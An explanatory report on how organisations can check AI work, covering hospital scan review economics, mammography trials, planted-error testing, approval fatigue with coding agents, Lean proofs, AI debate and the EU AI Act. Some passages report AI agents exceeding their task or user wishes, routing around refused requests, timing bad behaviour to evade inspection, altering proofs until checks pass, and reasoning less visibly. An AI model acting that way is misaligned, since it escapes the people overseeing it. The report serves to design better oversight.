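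Reviewers lose more time by trusting the AI too much than by trusting it too little. If the AI's error rate is well above the break-even rate, a reviewer who underestimates it tenfold saves about 12 minutes per task but has a net loss of 33.5 minutes once the extra errors are counted. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of overtrust on an AI reviewer that checked briefs written by another AI. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs, so it is only weak evidence of how people would behave.

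Lijo's formula assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find any error, but more time doesn't help with errors the reviewer can't recognise. A hospital should therefore measure how many more errors its radiologists catch when they take longer.

### Checking the riskiest readings

Checking takes much less work if the hospital can tell which scans are more likely to contain errors. Suppose a riskier tenth of the scans contains 8 of the 10 errors.

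| Scans checked | Errors among them | Monthly cost | Errors caught | Cost per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskier 1,000 | 8 | $5,000 | 2.4 | About $2,100 |
| Other 9,000 | 2 | $45,000 | 0.6 | $75,000 |
| All 10,000 | 10 | $50,000 | 3 | About $16,700 |

Checking the riskier tenth of scans pays once *L* exceeds about $2,100. If *L* is $20,000, checking every scan also meets the condition and leaves the hospital $10,000 a month better off, but checking only the riskier tenth leaves it $43,000 a month better off. The hospital should therefore apply the condition to each group of scans separately, because checking can be worthwhile on average even when thousands of the checks aren't worth their cost.

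Some errors do more harm than others, even where the AI is equally accurate. Suppose catching an error prevents a loss of $100,000 for patients on blood thinners and $10,000 for everyone else. With an error rate of 0.1% and a *d* of 30%, a check is worth $30 for the first group and $3 for the second. If each check costs $5, the hospital should check the AI's output only for patients on blood thinners.

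The most harmful errors may also be the rarest. In the earlier example, about one "yes" answer in 54 was wrong, but only one "no" in 19,000. Checking every "yes" would pay if catching a false alarm saved about $890. Checking every "no" would pay only if catching a missed bleed saved about $316,000. The savings might be that large if missed bleeds were often fatal, but the hospital would probably do better to check only the "no" answers for patients with worrying symptoms.

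An AI's own score can also help a hospital choose, if errors are more common among readings with certain scores.

### One reader or two

The best evidence for using AI scores in this way comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

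| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the source of the detection rates in the first row, also reports that the AI group needed 44.2% less reading. That is close to the 50% the programme would have saved by giving every woman a single reader.

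The second row covers interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening has missed them or before the next one is due. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the difference between the groups could be due to chance. But the interval narrowly rules out an increase of 20% or more, which is what the researchers had set out to do.

The trial both assigned readers by AI score and gave them the AI's help in finding cancers, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. The results support moving second readers to the mammograms the AI scores as higher risk. They don't show that low-scoring mammograms can safely go unread, because a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial.

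Norwegian data suggest that it might not be. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the newest version of the software used in MASAI gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but only 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists hadn't found at screening. Under the MASAI rule, more than half of the women with interval cancers would have had only one reader. Some of those cancers may not have been visible yet, so a second reader wouldn't have found them all.

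England launched a larger trial in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### Why some checks should be random

A hospital that checks only the riskiest 1,000 of its 10,000 scans can't tell whether the other 9,000 are still low-risk. If a software update added 900 errors to the unchecked scans, the checkers would find no more errors than before.

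Suppose the hospital also checks 100 of the 9,000 at random each month, for $500. This would correct very few errors for the money, because the radiologists would catch one about every 12 years. But if a fault made 10% of the readings in this group wrong, they would have a 95% chance of catching at least one error in the first month, even with a *d* of 30%. Since they almost never find errors in this group, a single one would be a reason to investigate.

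The cost condition leaves out the value of this warning. Suppose such a fault occurs once in ten years, and random checks reveal it a month sooner than anything else would. Ten years of checks cost $60,000, and the earlier warning prevents 900 wrong readings. The checks are therefore worth their cost if each wrong reading would have caused more than about $67 of harm.

A sample this small can reliably detect only large faults. If the error rate among the 9,000 rose to 1%, the radiologists would have only about a 26% chance of catching an error in the first month. When they catch one, the hospital should count it as 90 errors, because each scan in the sample represents 90. Adding it as a single error to those found in the riskier tenth would make the AI look much more accurate than it is.

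Random checks are more important when the AI might adapt to its overseers. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss agents that carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. They warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans or timing that hide bad behaviour. This is harder if the overseer might inspect any of its actions.

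### When one fault affects many patients

AI errors often have a common cause, so catching one can prevent others. A tired radiologist's misreading of a scan affects one patient, but a faulty AI update can cause the same mistake in every hospital that installs it. If catching one error leads the vendor to fix a fault that would have caused *N* more, it prevents a loss of (N + 1) × L, where L is the loss from one error.

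Suppose one in ten of the errors that radiologists catch leads to a repair that prevents 50 more errors in other hospitals. Catching an error then prevents six losses on average, one to the hospital's own patients and five to patients elsewhere, and the break-even value of *L* for checking everything falls from $16,700 to about $2,800. A hospital that considered only its own patients would check too little, which is a reason for vendors or national health services to share the cost of checking.

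When many hospitals use the same AI, many reviewers also have a chance to discover a fault. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of the errors the fault causes, there is about a 3% chance that the first ten to encounter such errors will all miss them. The chance is much higher if the errors are hard for every radiologist to recognise. Catching an error also doesn't help other hospitals if the radiologist corrects the report without telling the vendor.

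In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it influence care. The data differed enough from earlier data that the AI's threshold needed adjusting. A badly set threshold can cause errors throughout a screening programme, and a single adjustment can prevent many of them.

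### Planting known errors

A hospital can estimate *d* by planting errors, showing reviewers wrong readings of scans whose true results it already knows. The software records whether the reviewer objects, then reveals the planted error so that it can't affect a patient's treatment. Counting the real errors that reviewers catch isn't enough, because nobody knows how many they missed.

Suppose the hospital plants 40 errors in a month and reviewers catch 12. Its estimate of *d* is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 18% to 45%. If the reviewers also caught 3 real errors that month, and they catch 30% of real errors too, there were probably about 10 real errors:

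3 ÷ 0.30 = 10

This estimate is rough. Given the uncertainty about *d* alone, the true number could be from about 7 to 17, and chance variation in how many real errors reviewers catch widens the range further. Even if *d* were exactly 30%, reviewers would catch three or fewer of 20 real errors about 11% of the time. The hospital would need to plant about 320 errors to narrow the range for *d* to 25% to 35%.

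Results for individual reviewers are even less certain. If ten radiologists share the 40 planted errors, each sees only four. A radiologist with a *d* of 30% will miss all four about a quarter of the time, so the hospital shouldn't conclude from one bad month that someone is careless.

The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. If reviewers catch 30% of planted errors but only 10% of real ones, and they catch 3 real errors, the estimate will be 10 when there were actually about 30. Planting more errors of the same kind wouldn't correct this bias. It is likely to occur because whoever plants an error must know it is one, which favours errors that people can recognise. The hospital can reduce the bias by reusing the AI's own past mistakes, especially those revealed by biopsies or later scans rather than by reviewers. But it still can't plant kinds of errors that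 nobody has discovered.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests how large the difference can be. It reports that an automated checker for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, missed 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so invented examples may not be the only reason for the gap. Still, anyone who judged the checker by the invented attempts would have expected it to miss only about a third as many of the real actions as it did.

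A planted-error test should also measure how often reviewers overrule correct readings, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch all 40 planted errors but would also overrule every correct reading.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airports already test their security staff in a similar way. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the technique makes weapons appear more often, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measures how many weapons they find. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who find too few to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

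At the European airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied, screeners found 88% of the projected weapons. The researchers asked 51 professional screeners to rate how real 600 of the images looked. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images in which the weapon lay among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those in which it was in a bag.

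If unrealistic images are easier to spot, the 88% overstates how well screeners find realistic ones. But even if screeners found every unrealistic image, they must have found about 82% of the rest to reach 88% overall, so unrealistic images can't explain most of the high score. The screeners' ratings don't show whether even the realistic images are as hard to spot as a weapon that someone has deliberately hidden.

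Projected weapons are also meant to counter the low-prevalence effect. The experiments described earlier suggest that more frequent targets improve detection, though sometimes they also increase false alarms. Those experiments don't show how many more real weapons airport screeners find because of the projected ones.

The bell-curve model from the section on attention can be used to estimate roughly how planting errors might affect a hospital. Adding 40 planted errors to a month with 10 real ones would raise the share of wrong readings from 0.1% to 0.5%. If radiologists lowered their threshold for objecting to the level that minimized errors at the new rate, they would catch about 4 of the 10 real errors instead of 2, but would wrongly overrule between 5 and 6 correct readings instead of about 1. This would be worthwhile only if missing an error were more than about 2.6 times as harmful as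 overruling a correct reading.

So planting errors to measure *d* may also change it. The estimate describes how reviewers perform while they expect planted errors, and the hospital shouldn't assume they will do as well after the planting stops.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software companies face the same shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. Developers there submit each proposed code change as a pull request, which colleagues can comment on before it becomes part of the product. By April 2026, about 90% of these requests were labeled as AI-written.

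The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start.

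| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, even though the share of changes that got comments nearly halved. But about nine times as many changes went through without any human review.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but He and colleagues point out that reversals miss many defects and code that works but is hard to maintain. The result could mean that AI reviewers successfully replaced human ones, that the skipped reviews had rarely caught anything, or that the defects hadn't been found yet. The company could learn more by planting known bugs in a sample of changes and comparing how many the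 human and AI reviewers caught.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer read. A company could use the cost condition to decide which changes to review. A change to a button's colour can usually go unread, but a change to how the product stores passwords deserves careful review even if the AI rarely makes mistakes there.

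### Approving an agent's commands

Coding agents often ask their users for permission before running a command. Mitchell and colleagues describe how frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before starting work, so they can be critical when they have something substantial to judge.

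To test users' attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent and, at some point in each session, changed the text of one request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

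The company was testing its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so people might be more careful in real work. The test used only clearly dangerous commands, which should have been easier to catch. When Anthropic first described the checker, it said that people who carefully review every action would arguably be worse off using it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

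The checker also stops some harmless commands, and an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a checker with that *f* and a *d* of 89% would stop about four harmless commands for every dangerous one. That many false overrides could do serious harm in a hospital, but here the agent usually tries another approach. The harm from a false override, *M*, is therefore small enough that even a high *f* can be acceptable.

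AI agents could make people safer by asking for approval less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who has already approved 300 harmless ones and is likely to approve a malicious one too. For a rough estimate based on Anthropic's figures, suppose an agent runs 100 commands in a session and asks about all of them. If users catch 17% of dangerous commands in the first half and 5% in the second, they will catch 11% overall. Now suppose the agent asks only about the ten riskiest commands, and these include 80% of the dangerous ones. If users stay as alert as they were in the first half, they will catch about 14% of all dangerous commands while answering a tenth as many requests. Both rates are low, so asking less often can't be the only protection.

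People who face too many approval requests may stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't give users the information they needed, for example by showing a command that ran a script but not what the script would do. Some reports involved both problems.

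The number of approvals is also a poor guide to trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. It recommends that requests show whether an action can be undone, with stronger warnings for those that can't. The study also shows that refusing a request doesn't always prevent harm. One practitioner refused several requests, but the agent carried on using another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

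Users can let an agent act without asking and still oversee it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users more often approve actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, but how often they interrupt doesn't show how many dangerous actions they catch.

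Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for signs that review is failing, such as reviewers approving just as much in less time or disagreeing with the agent less often. Less disagreement could also mean that the agent has improved, and checking whether reviewers catch planted errors can help distinguish the two. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may start trying to improve their figures instead of their reviewing.

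They propose that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. If reviewers are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, about 86% of planted errors would trigger one of these. An organisation with such results should first reduce the number of requests, because otherwise it would be retraining nearly everyone for a problem its own system helped create.

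## Checking work that no human reviewer can judge

Asking for approval less often and retraining reviewers help only with errors that reviewers can recognise. Even an alert, practised expert with plenty of time will miss other errors, and overseers can't measure how common these are by planting errors. When overseers can't rely on reviewers' judgement, they have to rely instead on a mechanical check, later events, another AI system, or limits on the damage an unnoticed error could do.

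### Proofs that a computer can check

The strictest mechanical checks are in mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, an author writes out the definitions, the statement to be proved and every step of the proof. A program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. A faulty step fails whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable AI wrote it.

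In October 2026, the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups are the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the theorem lists the basic building blocks of the finite ones. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. At one line a second, day and night, a person would need about 16 months to read them all.

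Human reviewers had missed a mistake in the original proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports a problem in the published argument for one part, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proves the theorem another way. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, says the theorem is true but its proof was wrong. The flaw had stood for nearly 40 years, according to 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

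### Does the statement say what was meant?

The kernel cannot check whether the statement being proved is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses its "natural numbers", which include zero. The resulting statement looks right and produces no error in Lean, but it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

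That mistake would do little harm, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is easier to prove than the intended one is more dangerous. If someone defined "simple group" so strictly that no group qualified, the classification would be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof of it.

People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. For the classification, Xena counts about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions, or roughly one line in 7,700 of the project. That is a manageable amount to read, but the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional cases on the list. The blogger thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. The proof is good evidence that the list leaves nothing out, since an incomplete list would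 make the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence that the list contains nothing extra, because a list with too many entries would still cover every group.

The label "checked in Lean" can also cover less than a reader assumes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with Lean code. Xena found that in about 38 of 290 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean hasn't checked the proof of the conjecture.

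Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean succeeds when the code passes, so it may change the argument until the code passes. They argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They also show that no program could translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully. Such a mismatch matters to a reader who wants to reuse the written argument, but not to one who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

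Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral researcher in Montreal, accepts results verified in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He doesn't consider himself to know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He is right that most people who accept a Lean proof are relying on testimony, but Lean's proof-checking kernel is an unusually reliable source. It applies the same rules to every proof, and other people can repeat the check, though this can require powerful hardware. Xena's author ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and could compile it only after the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores. Repeating a check with the same kernel would also repeat any bug in it, and Lean has already had one bug of the kind that can let a false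 proof through.

An accepted proof of something known to be false would show that Lean's kernel had failed. A separately written checker might also reveal a failure by rejecting a proof that Lean had accepted. Mathematicians could test the definitions by asking for Lean proofs of facts they already know, such as that the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements. If a definition were wrong, some of these proofs would probably be impossible.

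Engineers can state some properties of software precisely, such as that a program never reads outside its own memory. They could let an AI write the program if it also supplied a proof that the program has that property, though they would still have to decide whether that property was the one that mattered. This method doesn't work for a brain scan, because nobody can write down in logic exactly which images show a bleed.

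### Waiting for the outcome

An overseer who can't judge an answer today may be able to judge it later, just as someone who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether it happens. This requires trusting that the outcome will become visible, that someone will record it, and that the record will reach whoever is responsible for the AI. The AI also keeps working while the overseer waits.

Suppose the AI starts to miss a kind of slow bleed that no radiologist recognises on a scan. It misses 20 a month, and patients come back ill after three months. By the time the first one returns, about 60 people will have gone home with an untreated bleed. If doctors can still treat them, the delay will have done serious harm, but the hospital can use what it has learned. If the bleeds are fatal, the hospital will learn of the AI's misses only from patients' deaths. If an AI agent could cause a single disaster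 large enough to ruin the organisation using it, waiting for outcomes would be useless, because there would be no later cases to protect.

Some errors don't show up in any single case. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges saw a risk score for each offender and could depart from its suggestion. Their departures followed a racial pattern that became visible only when researchers analysed many sentences together. Nobody had required the judges to record their reasons in a form that others could assess.

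Lumbroso recommends recording every important choice along with the condition that would have reversed it. For example, an AI agent that keeps the newer of two versions of a file might note that the older one refers to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reader can check a year later whether that was true. The agent may have made up the reason, but the check could then show that it was false. If the agent had written only "resolved", the reader would have nothing to check.

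Since a hospital may never hear about some missed bleeds, it could invite a random sample of patients with "no" readings back for a second scan after a few weeks. If one in a hundred of these patients had a missed bleed that a later scan would show, 300 follow-ups would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the scans found bleeds that were missing from the outcome log, the hospital would know that waiting for reports of missed bleeds was not working.

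### Asking another AI for criticism

Finding a flaw in an answer is often easier than producing the answer, so an AI critic may help a judge who couldn't have solved the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. The judge, a weaker model, read the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decided whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the only argument the judge read was the proposer's defence of its own answer.

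The researchers tried five pairs of models and scored the judges with equal weight on recognising right and wrong answers. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100, although one of these gains shrank to 7 under a simpler prompt. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first message added almost nothing.

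In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges checked less for themselves. One judge worked through the problem itself before 82% of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer. That fell to 31% when it also heard a critic, because the judge summarised what the two sides had said instead of testing it.

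These judges were AI models, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Elasky and colleagues cite work from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes described problems that weren't there. They suggest asking, before relying on a critic, whether it judges answers better than the judge does alone and whether the judge will check what it says. An organisation can test both on problems with known answers. If judges accept as many wrong answers with the critic as without it, the critic isn't helping.

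### Debate before a less informed judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person decides who is right. Proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend convincingly than to refute, which would let even a judge who knows less than the debaters find the truth. They want to use the judge's verdicts to train AI systems as well as to check them.

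Early tests of debate had mixed results. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024 when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, to 70.1%, while hearing from a single AI adviser lowered it by 1.3 points. AI judges told to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5% accuracy with debate.

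Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about their topic. The procedure had three steps:

1. The judge chose between a true and a false statement and rated their own confidence.
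2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement each. They wrote three short messages apiece, and neither saw the other's message until the round was over.
3. The judge read the debate and chose again.

Other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true. The researchers also ran debates with AI judges.

| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
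|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| People | One adviser | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The improvement in the first row is statistically significant but easy to overrate. These people started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even a debate that confused them into guessing would have raised their accuracy by about 9 points. With fewer than 100 people in the group, guessers could also have reached the final score of 58% by luck. A larger pool, which included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, was right about 61% of the time, which is harder to attribute to chance. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, brought accuracy to 65%.

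Judges who end up right 58% of the time are too unreliable to overrule an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If such judges had the final word on 10,000 answers, they would get about 4,200 wrong. Debate would be more useful for choosing which of a very accurate AI's answers to investigate. The judges' confidence might help with that choice, since those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, although only 28% of judgements were that confident.

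The results for AI judges are less encouraging. GPT-5.2 improved, but Gemma's accuracy fell sharply, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell by an amount that could be due to chance. In another test, panels of three copies of the same model discussed each debate. Outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 26% of the time, but an incorrect one only 18% of the time. On panels of different models, the figures were reversed, which supports the earlier point that agreement among copies is poor evidence.

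Judges who start with the right answer and abandon it after hearing the debate would be the most direct sign that debate was failing. An organisation could count them by running debates on questions it already knows the answers to, with each side defending the correct answer half the time.

### Breaking the work into parts

A long piece of work may be impossible to judge as a whole but easy to check in pieces. The procedure is to list the claims the work depends on, check each one separately and give the results to whoever makes the final decision. In an earlier method called Chain-of-Verification, models check their own drafts this way.

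In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested AI auditors that looked for security flaws in computer code. The auditors read each function, a short section of a program, along with notes from an analysis tool. Liu and Gao had falsified some of the notes. False assurances listed a missing safety check as present, and false alarms listed an existing check as missing. An auditor could detect either by reading the code.

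False assurances reduced accuracy much more than false alarms did. One model found 75% of the flawed functions when the notes were true but only 64% when they were false assurances, and the worst-affected models lost 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and for some models they improved it. The model that fell from 75% to 64% disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. It usually looked for and found a check that it was told was missing, but it tended to move on when told that a check was present, much as people do when a machine raises no alarm.

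The model could catch most of these false assurances when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim separately. It rejected 76% of them, along with 79% of false alarms. When they gave the auditor the results of such checks on new code with false assurances, the share of flawed functions it found rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's share rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Simply telling the auditor to treat assurances as unverified seemed to work even better at first, but it failed when the researchers repeated the test on other code.

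Checking claims separately can produce many false objections when the work is nearly always right. The first model rejected only 2% of true assurances. But suppose each piece of work depends on 20 claims, one piece in a thousand contains a false claim, and the model makes its mistakes independently. Out of 10,000 pieces, it would object to about 8 of the 10 wrong ones and about 3,300 of the right ones. Someone would have to investigate all these objections, so the procedure would mostly be useful where a second check takes little effort.

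Overseers who check the parts must also trust that the list of claims is complete and that the parts fit together. If every part passes but the whole is later found to be wrong, either the list omitted something or a check failed. Planting false assurances among the claims, to see whether the checks catch them, would help overseers tell which happened.

Adding more layers of AI doesn't remove the need for trust. Lumbroso describes chains in which agents supervise other agents and each learns what the one above it tends to approve. Small misunderstandings can then add up without anyone noticing. A reason that a person can check against the original work is more useful than a series of approvals. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning first, so reading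 that reasoning is becoming a less dependable aid.

### Limiting the damage

An overseer who can't find errors in an AI's work can still restrict what the AI can do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that an agent's potential for harm grows with its access and with the stakes of its task. An agent that can only read a hospital's records, for example, can't delete them by mistake, so the overseer relies on the restriction instead of the agent's judgement.

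Making actions reversible helps only if someone notices the error in time. An agent that moves unwanted files to a folder for 30 days is safer than one that deletes them at once, but not if the hospital first needs the files at the end of the year. An action should stay reversible for longer than mistakes usually take to surface. Some actions can't be undone, such as operating on a patient or sending confidential records to a stranger. For those, the hospital could require evidence from outside the AI, so that a "yes" from the AI leads to a second kind of scan before surgery.

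Staged use limits how many people an error reaches while its consequences are still unknown. Suppose a faulty update makes 1% of readings wrong, and outcomes take three months to reveal this. If the hospital uses the update on all 10,000 scans a month, patients will receive about 300 wrong readings before the first outcome arrives. If it uses the update on 500 a month, they will receive about 15. But if it expands to full use after one month without visible problems, they will receive about 205, so the first stage has to last longer than outcomes take to arrive.

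Even a long first stage is a small sample, so it can reveal only large faults. If outcomes eventually reveal 30% of errors, the hospital would learn of four or five of the new version's errors in the first 1,500 readings, compared with fewer than one of the old version's. Staged use could also falsely reassure overseers about an agent that behaves well until it has more access.

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents took sustained action against real people, beyond anything their task called for. The UK institute had given them internet access to match the tools a real attacker would have. Afterwards, in 2026, it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened control of internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing after completing the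 first phase of this work.

The agents' instructions didn't keep them within their task, which is a reason to enforce limits by withholding access. Any effect outside the permitted area, even a harmless one, shows that a limit has failed. An organisation can look for weaknesses before a limit fails by hiring people to try to get past the restrictions and by practising recovery. If a hospital's staff can't restore last week's records in a drill, they shouldn't treat an agent's changes to those records as reversible.

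## Who answers for the error, and what the law asks of overseers

Restricting what an AI can do limits the harm from errors that nobody catches, but some of those errors will still injure people. Someone then has to decide how to divide the fault among the person who reviewed the AI's answer, the organisation that used the AI and the company that built it. The European Union's AI Act assigns duties to the organisation and the company in advance. American courts mostly take up the question after a patient has been harmed.

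### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act applies to high-risk AI systems. It requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
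- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure

The text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, defines automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for some systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. A second opinion that copies the first adds nothing, whether it comes from a person or an AI model, and *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act, stresses that the second person can't simply countersign the first one's decision.

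The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article places a duty directly on the radiologist who reviews the readings, though a patient may still be able to sue that radiologist under national law.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the AI Act mentions. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act places too much responsibility for it on providers, when working conditions also cause it. A vendor can put a warning about automation bias on the screen, but it can't stop a hospital from assigning one radiologist 300 readings in a shift. Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that regulators could easily enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Even if they could, a radiologist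 who knows about automation bias might still miss a bleed on a scan.

### When the duties apply

These duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some tools for hiring or policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety certification, including many medical devices.

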